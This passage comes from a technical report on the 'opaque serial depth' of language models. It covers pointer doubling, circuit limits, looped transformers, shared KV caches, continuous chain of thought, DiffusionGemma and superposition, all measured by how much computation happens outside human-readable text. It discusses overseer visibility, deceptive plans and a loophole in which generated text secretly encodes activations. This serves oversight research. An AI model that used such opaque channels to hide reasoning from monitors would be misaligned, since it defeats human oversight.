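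Writing a very short text adds almost nothing to what a fixed number of layers can compute. Li and colleagues showed that a model that writes only about $\log n$ tokens stays within TC0, because a circuit can try every possible text at the same time. Ten binary tokens, for example, allow 1,024 texts. The circuit computes what the model would write next after each partial text, then keeps the one text whose tokens all match. Each extra token doubles the number of texts, so this method fails once the text is long. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) similarly finds that a logarithmic number of written steps adds little, while a number proportional to the input length adds more.

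Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on the shuffling problem. Without a CoT, accuracy was mostly around 20%, no better than guessing among five possibilities. With a CoT, even shallow models learned the task. Training on written steps also gives a model more information about how to solve the problem, which could explain the gain. To test this, the researchers trained other models to predict the same intermediate results without being able to read them back as text. These models did worse than the CoT models, which suggests that the extra serial steps helped too, not just the extra information.

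Sheffield and colleagues note that a model must rely on its chain of thought in some way to compute functions that need more depth than it has. It is hard to tell which functions these are, because many tasks that look serial can be computed in parallel.

### Sixteen lookups in four rounds

Suppose there are 17 boxes, each labelled with a letter and holding a note that names another box. Someone starts at box K and has to follow 16 notes. The path, which nobody knows in advance, is

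$$K \to D \to R \to B \to M \to T \to A \to P \to G \to S \to E \to N \to J \to C \to Q \to F \to H$$

A person working alone has to open 16 boxes one after another, because each box contains a note naming the next. With a helper at every box, four rounds are enough. In each round, every helper goes to the box named on their own note and reads the note there. Once all the helpers have read, they each replace their own note with a copy of the one they read.

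| Round | Note in K before | What that box's note says | Note in K after | Steps it now covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | R | R | 2 |
| 2 | R | M | M | 4 |
| 3 | M | G | G | 8 |
| 4 | G | H | H | 16 |

In the second round, K's helper reads M in box R because R's helper also replaced a note in the first round. If $f_m(x)$ is the box that lies $m$ steps after $x$, each round computes

$$f_{2m}(x) = f_m(f_m(x))$$

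for every $x$ at once. This method is called pointer doubling. A chain of 1,000 lookups would take ten rounds. The price is more total work. Seventeen helpers making four lookups each make 68, compared with 16 for one person, and most of the 68 turn out to be irrelevant to K.

Transformers are well suited to this method because one layer can do one round. Attention lets all positions work in parallel, each fetching information from whichever earlier position its current vector points to.

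Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, tested this on a task that chains lookups within a string of letters. One hop means finding the previous occurrence of the current letter and moving to the letter after it. In the string "baebcabebdea", the last letter is "a". The previous "a" is followed by "b", so one hop gives "b". The "b" before that one is followed by "c", so two hops give "c". They proved that a transformer can make $k$ hops with

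$$\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$$

layers (the brackets mean rounding down), which is six layers for 16 hops.

Trained models matched the formula. Six-layer models did well on up to 16 hops, five-layer models on up to 8 and four-layer models on up to 4. Their attention patterns also corresponded closely to the intermediate results in the construction. A one-layer transformer must write at least $k$ tokens to make $k$ hops unless it is very wide. On a 16-hop problem, an overseer could therefore see sixteen written steps from the one-layer model but none from the six-layer model.

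Doubling may also be the best that a transformer can do here. Sanford and colleagues showed that the number of layers in a fairly narrow model must grow with $\log k$, assuming a well-known conjecture about parallel computers. The conjecture is that machines that each hold a small part of a network need about $\log N$ rounds of messages to tell one ring of $N$ points from two rings of half the size. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) gives matching results for a wider group of graph problems under the same conjecture.

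### Shuffles, networks and automata

The same idea works whenever steps can be combined before the start of the chain is known. Shuffling five cards twice has the same effect as a single shuffle, so a circuit can combine a long list of shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. The depth needed grows with the logarithm of the list's length, even though the problem is probably outside TC0.

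Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton on an input of length $T$ with a number of layers proportional to $\log T$. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states that moves from state to state as it reads its input, so following it directly takes $T$ steps. Many automata need only a fixed number of layers. For example, one layer can track whether a string has an even or odd number of 1s so far by counting the 1s and checking whether the total is even. A fixed number is not enough for automata that contain something as complicated as the shuffles of five cards, unless TC0 = NC1.

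Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, worked out how many layers such shortcuts need. To decide whether a string of length $n$ belongs to a given regular language, which is any set of strings that a finite automaton can recognise, their construction needs

$$4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$$

layers. A model with 32 layers could therefore handle 64 symbols, and one with 80 layers could handle 262,144. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, which ignores the rounding in the formula.) Tracking five-card shuffles is one such problem, so an 80-layer model could in principle combine a quarter of a million shuffles without writing anything.

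To determine whether a path connects two points in a network, Merrill and Sabharwal instead repeatedly double the path length being checked. Two points are joined by a path of at most $2m$ links if some midpoint is within $m$ links of both. Their construction takes $18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ layers for $n$ points, so 32 layers are enough for 128 points and 80 layers for about 2.1 billion. But it also needs $n^3$ blank tokens, one for every combination of start, midpoint and end, which is about 2.1 million tokens for 128 points. With a context of a million tokens, the construction can handle at most 99 points, however many layers the model has. It also needs some attention heads that can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, which standard language models lack.

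They then trained models on a version of the shuffling task that uses only some of the possible shuffles. Each doubling of the sequence length required about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the theoretical construction. Extra width helped much less. Doubling the width of six-layer models let the best ones track only about seven more shuffles.

Shortcuts that models learn can be fragile. Liu and colleagues trained transformers of up to 16 layers on 19 automata with inputs of length 100. The best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy for every automaton, but training was unstable and results varied a lot between runs. Models that had learned to tell whether the number of 1s in an input was even or odd did worse when the proportion of 1s differed from training, apparently because they relied on the count of 1s and had rarely seen those counts. They also did worse on longer inputs. Models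 trained to write out each step kept perfect accuracy in both tests.

### Where doubling stops working

In the box example, every helper can read every note, but a token in a standard language model can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, used this restriction to design a task where doubling doesn't help. The prompt lists $L$ lookup tables and ends with a query. Solving the task takes $L$ lookups in a row, and each lookup after the first needs both the previous result and a number from the query. Because the tables come before the query, the model cannot work out any jumps in advance at the tables' tokens. It has to do the lookups one at a time at the end of the prompt, where the necessary information is available.

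Chen and colleagues proved that a transformer with $L$ layers cannot solve this task if

$$H d p \le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

where $H$ is the number of attention heads, $d$ the size of the vectors each head works with, $p$ the number of bits per number and $n$ the length of the prompt. One more layer is enough to solve it, and so is a single layer with a CoT. If tokens could also look forwards, about $\log L$ layers would do, because doubling would work again.

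This was the first limit of this kind on multi-layer transformers to be proved without relying on a conjecture, but it doesn't constrain any real model. For two layers, the exponent is 1/256. With a prompt of a million tokens, the right-hand side is about 1.06, so the theorem rules out only a model with one head that handles a single one-bit number. A small two-layer model with 16 heads, 64 numbers per head and 16 bits per number has a product of 16,384, so the theorem would apply to it only for prompts longer than about $10^{1079}$ tokens.

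Stronger results will be hard to get from circuit theory. Chen and colleagues explain that the best proven limits on TC0 circuits apply to circuits with only slightly more than $n$ wires, while simulating a single attention layer takes at least about $n^2$ wires. Their proof avoids this obstacle by using the fact that no position attends to later ones.

### Planning under uncertainty

Some problems appear to have no shallow circuits of polynomial size, even when every part of the circuit has access to the whole input. The main candidates are the P-complete problems, which are the hardest in P. If any one of them had polynomial-size circuits whose depth grew only as a power of $\log n$, then so would every problem in P. Most theorists think some problems in P have no such circuits.

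Planning is on this list. A Markov decision process is a standard model of planning under uncertainty. It has a set of states, a choice of actions in each state, a probability for each result of an action, and rewards. A planner wants the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total reward. It can find one by working backwards from the end:

$$V_t(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s') \Big]$$

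where $V_t(s)$ is the best expected reward from state $s$ at step $t$ onwards, $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for action $a$, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$. Every value at step $t$ needs the values at step $t+1$.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finding the best policy is P-complete, but that the problem becomes easy to solve in parallel when each action has only one possible result. This is because a planner can then find the best two-step route between every pair of states, join these into four-step routes, and keep doubling the length. Doubling doesn't work when results are random, because the planner can't be sure of reaching a chosen midpoint, and the best action depends on the values of all the states it might reach.

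Planning of this kind illustrates the argument for depth bounds. A model can solve such problems by writing polynomially many tokens, but if the conjecture holds, no fixed number of layers is enough to solve problems of every size without those tokens.

Even plans that involve no chance can be hard to shorten, because doubling needs an entry for every state. A situation described by 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million possible states. In Liu and colleagues' general construction for automata, the width of the feed-forward blocks grows with the square of the number of states, so here it would be about a trillion. A model could still find a shortcut outside this construction by exploiting the structure of the situation.

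Planning can also be too hard for written reasoning. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that when the planner cannot fully observe the current state, planning is as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory. Pérez, Shirmohammadi and colleagues proved that computing the best policy can take exponential time when the prompt gives the number of steps as a numeral, so that 1,000,000 steps takes only seven digits to write. In the worst case, no text of polynomial length would then be enough.

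*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that answering mathematical questions, simulating many interacting bodies, and solving sequential decision problems in general are inherently serial tasks. The paper acknowledges that this concerns the worst cases. A parallel method might handle most cases that come up in practice, or give approximate answers that are good enough.

### One model and one short problem

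All of these classes describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) state that transformers may easily solve the same problems when $n$ is small. Knowing that a problem is P-complete therefore doesn't tell us the number of steps at which a 60-layer model must fail when the problem fits on a page.

Planning ten steps ahead by working backwards takes ten rounds, each consisting of weighted sums and a choice of the largest. If a model could do each round in three layers, an illustrative figure, a 60-layer model would have room for 20 steps. This is consistent with the theory, provided the model is wide enough to hold the values of all the states. On the shuffling problem, the same model could handle 8,192 shuffles under Merrill and Sabharwal's formula. The number of steps a person would write down is therefore a poor guide to the number of layers a model needs,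 because the relation between them differs greatly from task to task.

Most of the impossibility results also concern exact answers. A deceptive plan would only have to work, and finding a good enough plan may take much less serial computation than finding the best one. Some problems are provably hard even to approximate, but this has to be shown for each problem separately.

Finally, the theory describes what some setting of the weights could compute. If no setting can solve a problem, training cannot help, but a proof that suitable weights exist does not show that training will find them. In experiments by Sanford and colleagues and by Merrill and Sabharwal, training came close to the theoretical constructions, but the models were small and each was trained on only one type of artificial task. Language models learn mostly from text in which people write out their steps, and it is unclear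 how often this teaches them to do the same work in parallel.

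## How latent recurrence changes the bound

The limits in the previous section apply to models that run each layer once per token, not to models with latent recurrence. Latent recurrence can raise a model's opaque serial depth slightly, a thousandfold or without limit, depending on what the model feeds back and how often.

The table lists the main designs, starting with those whose depth grows most slowly as the text gets longer. $L$ is the number of layers, $T$ the number of tokens and $D$ the width. The notation $O(\dots)$ means that depth grows no faster than the expression in brackets, up to a constant factor. The entries for Mamba, DeltaNet and looped transformers come from Sheffield and colleagues, and the rest come from Brown-Cohen and colleagues.

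| Design | What the model carries forward unread | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Nothing from later layers to earlier ones | $O(L(\log T + \log D))$ |
| Mamba, DeltaNet | A state that each token updates linearly | Moderately above a standard transformer |
| Transformer looped $k$ times | The last layer's output, for the same token | $k$ times one forward pass |
| Nonlinear recurrent network | A state that each token updates nonlinearly | $O((L + T)\log D)$ |
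| Continuous CoT | The final vector, as the next input, for $T_{cot}$ steps | $O(L\,T_{cot}(\log T + \log D))$ |
| Opaque memory | Vectors saved from earlier uses of the model | No bound in $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

The first formula restates the count for ordinary transformers, which came to 5,340 steps for the hypothetical 60-layer model.

### States that pass from token to token

A classic recurrent network has no attention. Each of its layers keeps a vector called the state and updates it at every token:

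$$h_t = \sigma(W h_{t-1} + U x_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the state after token $t$, $x_t$ is the input from the layer below, $W$ and $U$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. In the grid of tokens and layers from the first section, information can now move right without moving up a row. A path can therefore take $L$ steps up and $T$ steps to the right. Each step involves a sum over the width, so the bound becomes $O((L + T)\log D)$.

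With a width of 8,192, each update takes at least 13 rounds of addition, so the bound over a million tokens is more than 13 million steps. Any text the network writes along the way doesn't interrupt this chain of steps, because the state carries forward without passing through the text.

Mamba and DeltaNet are newer designs that also carry a state from token to token, but their updates are linear:

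$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + b_t$$

The network computes $A_t$ and $b_t$ from the current token's input, without using the previous state. Two updates in a row then have the same form as one:

$$h_t = (A_t A_{t-1})\,h_{t-2} + (A_t b_{t-1} + b_t)$$

A circuit can therefore combine the updates in pairs before it knows the starting state, as with the card shuffles in the previous section, so a million updates take 20 rounds. In practice the software usually runs these models one token at a time because this uses fewer computing resources, but that doesn't change their depth, which is defined by the shallowest circuit that computes the same result. Nonlinear updates generally can't be combined this way, because combining two makes a more complicated function than either one, and a million combined may have no compact form.

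Combining updates takes more steps in DeltaNet than in Mamba. Mamba's $A_t$ only rescales each number in the state, so each round needs little more than a multiplication and an addition. DeltaNet's $A_t$ mixes the numbers with one another, so each round needs a matrix multiplication. If the matrices had 128 rows, one multiplication would take about eight steps and 20 rounds would take about 160, compared with 89 for a whole layer of the 60-layer transformer. Sheffield and colleagues call the overhead logarithmic for Mamba and polylogarithmic (growing as a power of the logarithm) for DeltaNet.

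Kimi-K3 is the main large example. Its unusually high depth comes from a DeltaNet variant called Kimi Delta Attention, but is still below the ceiling of 17,000 steps for open reasoning models. With a nonlinear state of the same length, its depth would have been in the millions. Sheffield and colleagues find the extra depth somewhat concerning, but probably less so than the same depth from stacked layers. A plausible reason is that a stacked layer can apply a new nonlinear function at every step, while a chain of linear updates of any length is equivalent to a single linear update.

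### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer sends each token's vectors through the same layers several times before it predicts the next token. Running the 60-layer model's whole stack twice gives a depth of

$$2 \times 5{,}340 = 10{,}680$$

A model that runs 60 layers twice has the same depth as one with 120 different layers, but it stores only half as many layer weights. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model architectures, describes two open models of this kind. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs 22 layers twice, for an effective depth of 44 layers, and ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs 48 layers four times, for an effective depth of 192.

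Many designs loop only part of the stack. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a model called Huginn with two layers at the start, four in a loop and two at the end. With 32 loops, a token passes through

$$2 + 4 \times 32 + 2 = 132$$

layers, although the model has only eight. During training, the number of loops varied at random, so whoever runs the model can choose how many to use. Huginn can also stop early, when two successive loops give nearly the same prediction. In one test, questions about moral scenarios took an average of 3.5 more loops than questions about high school mathematics.

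A looped model has no single depth, so Sheffield and colleagues recommend tracking the maximum depth that a deployed model actually uses. They don't consider looping a sharp departure from current practice, since a looped model can be as shallow as an ordinary one. But looping makes depth easy to add. At their estimated growth rate for ordinary transformers, doubling the depth would take three to four years, while adding a second loop doubles it immediately.

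### Sharing a cache between loops

Multiplying by the number of loops gives the right bound only if each loop has its own record of earlier tokens. During text generation, this record is the KV cache, which stores the keys and values that attention computed for those tokens so that they needn't be computed again. A looped model produces new keys and values in every loop, so the cache grows with the number of loops, as *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out. With many loops, it can become too large for the available memory.

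Geiping and colleagues save memory by giving each token a fixed number of cache slots and reusing them. In their example with 16 slots, the 17th loop overwrites what the first one stored. Reusing slots did not lower Huginn's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

A smaller example shows what this does to depth. Suppose that a model runs ten loops per token and has five slots. Loop 6 overwrites the slot that loop 1 used, loop 7 overwrites the slot of loop 2, and so on. When the next token enters its first loop, it reads the first slot, which now contains a result from the previous token's sixth loop. Writing (token, loop) for each stage, information can travel along the path

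$$(1,6) \to (2,1) \to \dots \to (2,6) \to (3,1) \to \dots \to (3,6) \to (4,1)$$

Each token carries the result from loop 1 to loop 6, which adds five passes through the looped layers to the chain. No token runs more than ten loops, but after 1,000 tokens the chain is about 5,000 passes long. Geiping and colleagues likewise write that the computation becomes deeper than the number of loops when a token's early loops attend to later loops of previous tokens.

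If the 60-layer model ran its stack ten times with separate caches, its depth would be 53,400 steps no matter how much it wrote. If the loops instead shared five cache slots, each generated token would add 26,700 steps, or about 26.7 million over 1,000 tokens. A developer who discloses only the number of loops per token has therefore not bounded the depth of a whole answer.

The route exists only if two conditions hold. First, the model must generate the tokens one at a time. Software normally runs a whole prompt through the first loop before starting the second, so no prompt token can read another's output from a later loop. Second, a later loop must overwrite the keys and values that an earlier loop will read. If the second loop only reused the first loop's keys and values and stored none of its own, the cache would shrink just as much but carry no information from later loops back to earlier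 ones.

Geiping and colleagues also tried a more direct connection, in which each token's loops start from the previous token's final state instead of a random one. Huginn's predictions then settled one or two loops sooner on average. This connection adds all of a token's loops to the chain, instead of only five of ten.

### Reasoning in vectors

In a continuous chain of thought, the model doesn't sample a token at each reasoning step. It takes the vector from the last layer and uses it as the input for the next forward pass. Meta's COCONUT is the standard example. In the grid, this reopens the route from the top of one column to the bottom of the next, with no readable token in between. Each latent step adds a whole forward pass, so for the 60-layer model, 1,000 steps give

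$$1{,}000 \times 5{,}340 = 5{,}340{,}000$$

The model does as many serial steps as an ordinary model that writes 1,000 reasoning tokens, but an overseer of the ordinary model sees a word after every 5,340 steps.

Writing text at the same time doesn't restore the bound if the vector also gets through. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, designed a model that samples a token as usual but combines it with the last layer's vector before the next pass:

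$$\text{input}_t = (W^H h_{t-1}) \odot \sigma(W^G e_t)$$

Here $h_{t-1}$ is the vector from the previous pass, $e_t$ is the embedding of the sampled token, $W^H$ and $W^G$ are learned weights, $\sigma$ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector from the previous pass supplies the content, and the token controls how much of each entry passes through. A later design, *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026), also feeds back the outputs of individual attention and feed-forward blocks from the previous position.

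Wang and colleagues state that their feedback adds no asymptotic depth when the model generates text, because producing $T$ tokens takes $O(TL)$ serial steps with or without it. This is true of total depth, but the feedback increases opaque serial depth from one forward pass to as many passes as the model has generated tokens. In an ordinary transformer, the chain of steps must pass through a sampled token after every $L$ layers, while in theirs it can bypass every sampled token.

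### Memory that outlasts an answer

These chains end when the model finishes its answer, unless it can save vectors and read them back in a later conversation. Each conversation can then take a saved result, process it further and store it again. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that no formula in $L$, $T$ and $D$ can limit the depth of such a system. Counting the model's memory reads and writes would give a bound, but they expect it to be too high to reassure anyone. For the 60-layer model, a chain of 1,000 conversations with one forward pass in each would match the 5.34 million steps of a long continuous chain of thought.

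Memories stored as ordinary text don't add depth, because the chain then passes through something people can read. Sheffield and colleagues apply the same distinction to groups of agents, which become deeper if they exchange activations but not if they exchange text. They also treat a model's updates to its own weights while it works on an answer as adding depth, because these updates can carry unreadable information from the last layer back to the first. Ordinary training doesn't count, because it happens outside the system that solves the problem.

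They concede that slow loops seem less worrying than fast ones, but their definition makes no exception for loops that run only once a day or once a week.

### Which states count as readable

Every figure above depends on what we count as readable by people. If an overseer could read a continuous thought as easily as a word, COCONUT's depth would drop to that of a single forward pass.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose two tests of whether an intermediate state is readable. The first is whether people can use it to answer questions about the model's reasoning, such as which steps led to the answer or whether someone had altered the prompt. The second is how training shaped the state. It is more likely to be readable if training made it resemble human writing, and less likely if training also pushed it strongly towards other goals. Both tests are matters of degree. For their formula, they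 assume that continuous thoughts are unreadable, but they consider the question open. The "logit lens", which translates an internal vector into the tokens it would predict, might make these thoughts readable.

Sheffield and colleagues wanted a rule that someone can apply before training starts. They count an output as a readable point, or "natural-language-rooted", if it meets these conditions:

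- Pre-training taught the model to produce human-understandable material at that point. This includes code, images and audio as well as text.
- The model can output only tokens whose meaning comes from that pre-training, apart from a few with an assigned meaning, such as a marker for the end of the text.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data.
- Training has not adjusted the tokens as if they were continuous numbers, by passing error signals back through them from later computation.

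The last condition mostly follows from the others, but it is listed because such training is an especially likely way to make a state hard to read. The second condition rules out "abstract chain of thought", in which a model reasons in new tokens that have no link to human language. An overseer can see each token but cannot look up what it means, so the depth multiplies as it does with vectors.

The third condition closes a loophole. A developer could train one network to turn activations into long passages of text and another to turn the passages back into activations, then insert the pair between two forward passes. The system would appear to pass information in English, but the text would encode the activations almost intact.

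These rules don't require the text to make sense. If ordinary reinforcement learning turns a model's CoT into gibberish, the CoT still counts as readable and the depth doesn't change. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because nobody can predict legibility before training. They also considered requiring that the reasoning still work after another model has paraphrased it. That would be closer to what overseers need, but it can't be checked in advance either.

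The two approaches can differ on whether mixtures of token embeddings are readable. Suppose a model gives "bridge" a probability of 60% and "ferry" 40%. Ordinary sampling picks one of them. Some methods instead feed back a blend of the two embeddings, weighted 0.6 and 0.4. Sheffield and colleagues classify every such blend as unreadable, even a plain average of several sampled tokens, because pre-training never showed the model such an input and ordinary language has no equivalent. Under Brown-Cohen and colleagues' tests, a blend could count as readable if people could recover the model's reasoning from it. Google DeepMind has since tried to show this for one of its own models.

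### DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma, which Google released in 2026, generates text in blocks. It starts with a "canvas" of random tokens and revises all of them in repeated "denoising steps" until the text settles. Every position can attend to every other, so later words can influence earlier ones. Once a canvas is finished, the model adds it to the prompt and starts another.

Two things pass from one denoising step to the next. One is the current draft, made of ordinary tokens. The other is a vector for each position,

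$$S^t = \text{softmax}(\hat{\ell}^t)\, W_E$$

where $\hat{\ell}^t$ contains the scores for all possible tokens at step $t$, softmax turns them into probabilities, and $W_E$ is the table of token embeddings. Each vector is therefore a blend of embeddings, weighted by how likely the model considers each token.

In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated the opaque serial depth under both assumptions for a context of 256,000 tokens. Google developed DiffusionGemma from Gemma 4 26B A4B, an ordinary model.

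| Model | Depth | Relative to Gemma 4 26B A4B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

These are upper bounds from Brown-Cohen and colleagues' calculator, so they aren't comparable with the ceiling of 17,000, which uses Redwood's gates. The calculator's results can also depend on details of the code. It gives only 13,750 for Gemma 4 31B, even though that model is larger. The ratio of 608,016 to 23,571 is more dependable because both figures describe the same network.

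The higher figure assumes 48 denoising steps, the worst case. In practice, DiffusionGemma stops after 12 to 16. The two DiffusionGemma figures fit a fixed cost of 11,136 steps, presumably for reading the prompt, plus 12,435 for each denoising step:

$$11{,}136 + 48 \times 12{,}435 = 608{,}016$$

With 12 to 16 denoising steps, the depth would be about 160,000 to 210,000, or 8 to 10 times that of the ordinary model.

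Engels and colleagues tested whether the intermediate states are readable by removing most of the information from the vectors. At each position they kept the probabilities of only the eight most likely tokens, or only of tokens with a probability of at least 3%, and made the rest equal. Performance on coding, mathematics and science benchmarks did not drop. They then examined the remaining tokens on 800 prompts from real conversations. Under the 3% rule, most matched, or were close in meaning to, the word that finally appeared at that position or a nearby one. Under the eight-token rule, many looked arbitrary, because once one word had nearly all the probability, the other seven hardly mattered.

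This is good evidence that DiffusionGemma's vectors mostly contain guesses about the next draft, not a separate line of reasoning. The vectors are still harder to oversee than a CoT. A canvas has 256 positions, so with eight tokens at each, a reader would face 2,048 candidate tokens after every denoising step. The benchmarks also test whether the discarded information matters for ordinary performance, so a rare hidden use of it might not affect the scores.

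Sheffield and colleagues know of this work and still assign DiffusionGemma a high depth. They expect such analysis to become less effective as models grow. Engels and colleagues warn that the result relies on specific features of DiffusionGemma, such as a design that keeps the vectors close to token embeddings, and that a lot of reinforcement learning could make a similar model more opaque. So the choice is partly between repeating a measurement for every new model and using a rule that may overstate the depth of a model whose states are legible.

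Diffusion models that pass only tokens between steps avoid the problem. Both groups would count their depth as that of a single step, though Sheffield and colleagues suspect that the unfinished drafts passed between steps would be harder to follow than a chain of thought.

### What trained recurrent models have gained

Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion weights trained on about 800 billion tokens, shows both what loops can contribute and how a model can fail to use them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it solved 34.8% with its full number of loops and none with one loop. Geiping and colleagues also trained a twin that went through the middle layers only once. After 180 billion tokens of training, the looped model solved 9.0% and the twin 1.8%.

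Training Huginn took nearly as much computation per token as training an ordinary model with 32 billion weights, which accounts for part of this gain. OLMo 2, a conventional model with 7 billion weights and five times as much training data, solved 61.9% of the same problems. Geiping and colleagues argue that loops help most on harder tasks. Their mathematics scores support this claim, but their results on other benchmarks are less clear. The looped model led its twin by 7 percentage points on SciQ, which mostly tests recall of scientific facts, but by only 2 points on the harder ARC Challenge, where both models scored close to chance.

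The number of useful loops depended on the prompt. On ARC Challenge, Huginn stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained no worked examples, after about 20 with one example, and after 32 with 25 to 50 examples. In an earlier, failed training run, the model learned to ignore the output of the previous loop. It predicted text equally well with 1 loop or 32, so the extra loops increased its permitted depth without improving its predictions.

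More loops can also make a model perform worse. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026) reports the prediction error of small models.

| Model | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 6 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers, ordinary | 3.112 | | | |
| Three layers, trained with two loops | 5.685 | 3.055 | 3.288 | 4.970 |
| Six layers, ordinary | 2.951 | | | |

A model trained with two loops got worse when run with three and much worse with six, so a user cannot usefully deepen it just by raising the number of loops. Looping three layers twice gave only about a third of the improvement that six different layers gave, even though the two models are about equally deep. The six-layer model also has more weights, and a depth bound doesn't account for what those weights let it do at each step.

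*Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), a report from the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, describes a looped model with far more training. It has 3 billion weights, not counting embeddings, and its developers trained it on 28 trillion tokens. The base model scored 92.7 on GSM8K, against 85.9 for its predecessor, and 53.3 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, against 36.2. The developers also changed the training data, so these gains don't show how much the loop contributed. In separate tests of the design, they settled on two passes because more passes improved the model only marginally, slowed training considerably and made training less stable. Sharing the cache between the two passes halved its size but reduced the gain from looping, so they kept separate caches.

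Raschka describes a fairer test, a September 2026 study called SMELT, which compared looped and ordinary models with about the same computation per token, number of weights and cache size. The looped models ran the middle half of their layers twice and were narrower to compensate. According to the study's fitted curves, the looped models needed 6.8% to 18% less training computation to reach the same prediction error. That saving is enough to make two loops attractive to developers, but it gives little reason to expect them to use dozens.

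The full-bandwidth transformer has a much higher permitted depth. Wang and colleagues trained versions with 1 billion weights on up to 400 billion tokens. These matched or came close to ordinary models trained on about 1.5 times as many tokens, while using less than 1% more computation per generated token. Some versions also wrote shorter reasoning, as one would expect if they did part of the reasoning in their vectors. Raschka notes that this effect disappeared after instruction tuning, and that Wang and colleagues did not test whether adding ordinary layers would also shorten the reasoning.

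Wang and colleagues' training method suggests that the model uses only a little of this depth. Feeding each vector into the next token makes training slow, because the model must process the tokens one at a time. They instead processed all the tokens in parallel, in up to three runs, with each run after the first using the vectors from the previous one. Three-quarters of the training batches used one run, 22% used two and 3% used three. With three runs, a vector can influence the inputs of only the next two tokens, so training never directly rewarded a longer chain.

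Wang and colleagues also found that the vectors hardly changed after the third run. If the vectors have nearly settled by then, three parallel runs come close to what the model computes one token at a time, and a circuit about three forward passes deep could approximate that computation. For a model the size of the 60-layer example, that would be about 16,000 steps, instead of the 5.34 million that 1,000 tokens of feedback allow. However, the changes did not vanish, and they were measured on ordinary text, not on problems that demand long reasoning. Reinforcement learning on such problems could teach a model to use longer chains, which the architecture would already allow.

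## Width, superposition and parallel search

Latent recurrence lets a model take more sequential steps. Wider vectors, more precise numbers and more token positions let it do more at each step without adding many steps.

The hypothetical 60-layer model has a width of 8,192. With the usual proportions, its layers contain about 48 billion weights, and processing one token takes roughly one multiplication per weight. These multiplications are spread over 5,340 steps, an average of nine million per step. Doubling the width would raise the average to about 35 million but add only 240 steps.

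Each layer processes every token of a prompt at the same time, which multiplies the work per step again by the number of tokens. With 1,000 tokens, the model makes about nine billion multiplications per step. Greater precision mainly lets a vector hold more information. At 16 bits per number, a vector of this width holds 131,072 bits. Using 32-bit numbers would double that and add only a little depth.

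### Scoring 64 plans at once

Suppose a planner faces three choices in a row, with four options each time, which gives $4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$ possible plans. A person would probably score them one at a time, but a wide enough network can score all 64 in parallel, in the same number of steps it takes to score one.

Picking the best plan takes several more steps, because each comparison handles only two scores. The first round of comparisons leaves 32 plans, the next leaves 16, and after

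$$\log_2 64 = 6$$

rounds one plan remains. The number of rounds is the same if an opponent makes the second choice. The network then takes the highest score in each group of four, the lowest of each four results, and the highest of the last four, with two rounds for each.

| Choices in a row | Possible plans | Rounds of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | 6 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 12 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 20 |

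Each further choice adds two rounds but quadruples the number of plans. The network may also have to compute the effects of the choices in order, which adds steps in proportion to the plan's length. An exhaustive search therefore exceeds the network's width long before it exceeds its depth. With one number per plan, a vector of 8,192 numbers can hold every plan with six choices but not every plan with seven.

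The network may not need a number for every plan, though. If a plan's score is the sum of a score for each choice, 12 scores are enough for the 64 plans, and two rounds of comparison find the best option for all three choices at once. With ten such choices, 40 scores are enough to find the best of about a million plans. This shortcut fails when the value of one choice depends on another, as it often does in planning, but it could still produce a shortlist.

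### Storing more features than dimensions

A network can also store more items in a vector than the vector has numbers. Interpretability researchers describe a network's activations as combinations of features, such as "this text is in French" or "this option loses money". The network represents each feature as a direction and adds up the directions of the features that are present. If all the directions are at right angles, the network can read each feature without error from the others, but a space of 8,192 dimensions has room for only 8,192 such directions. Superposition means using more directions than that, which makes them overlap slightly.

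Three features can be stored in two dimensions as arrows of length 1, each at 120 degrees to the other two, but they then interfere with one another. The dot product of any two arrows is −0.5. If only feature A is present, reading A gives 1, while reading B or C gives −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero. If A and B are both present, reading either gives only 0.5. The scheme therefore works well when features are sparse, meaning few are present at once.

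More dimensions leave much more room. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so when $s$ other features are present, their combined interference is about

$$\sqrt{s/d}$$

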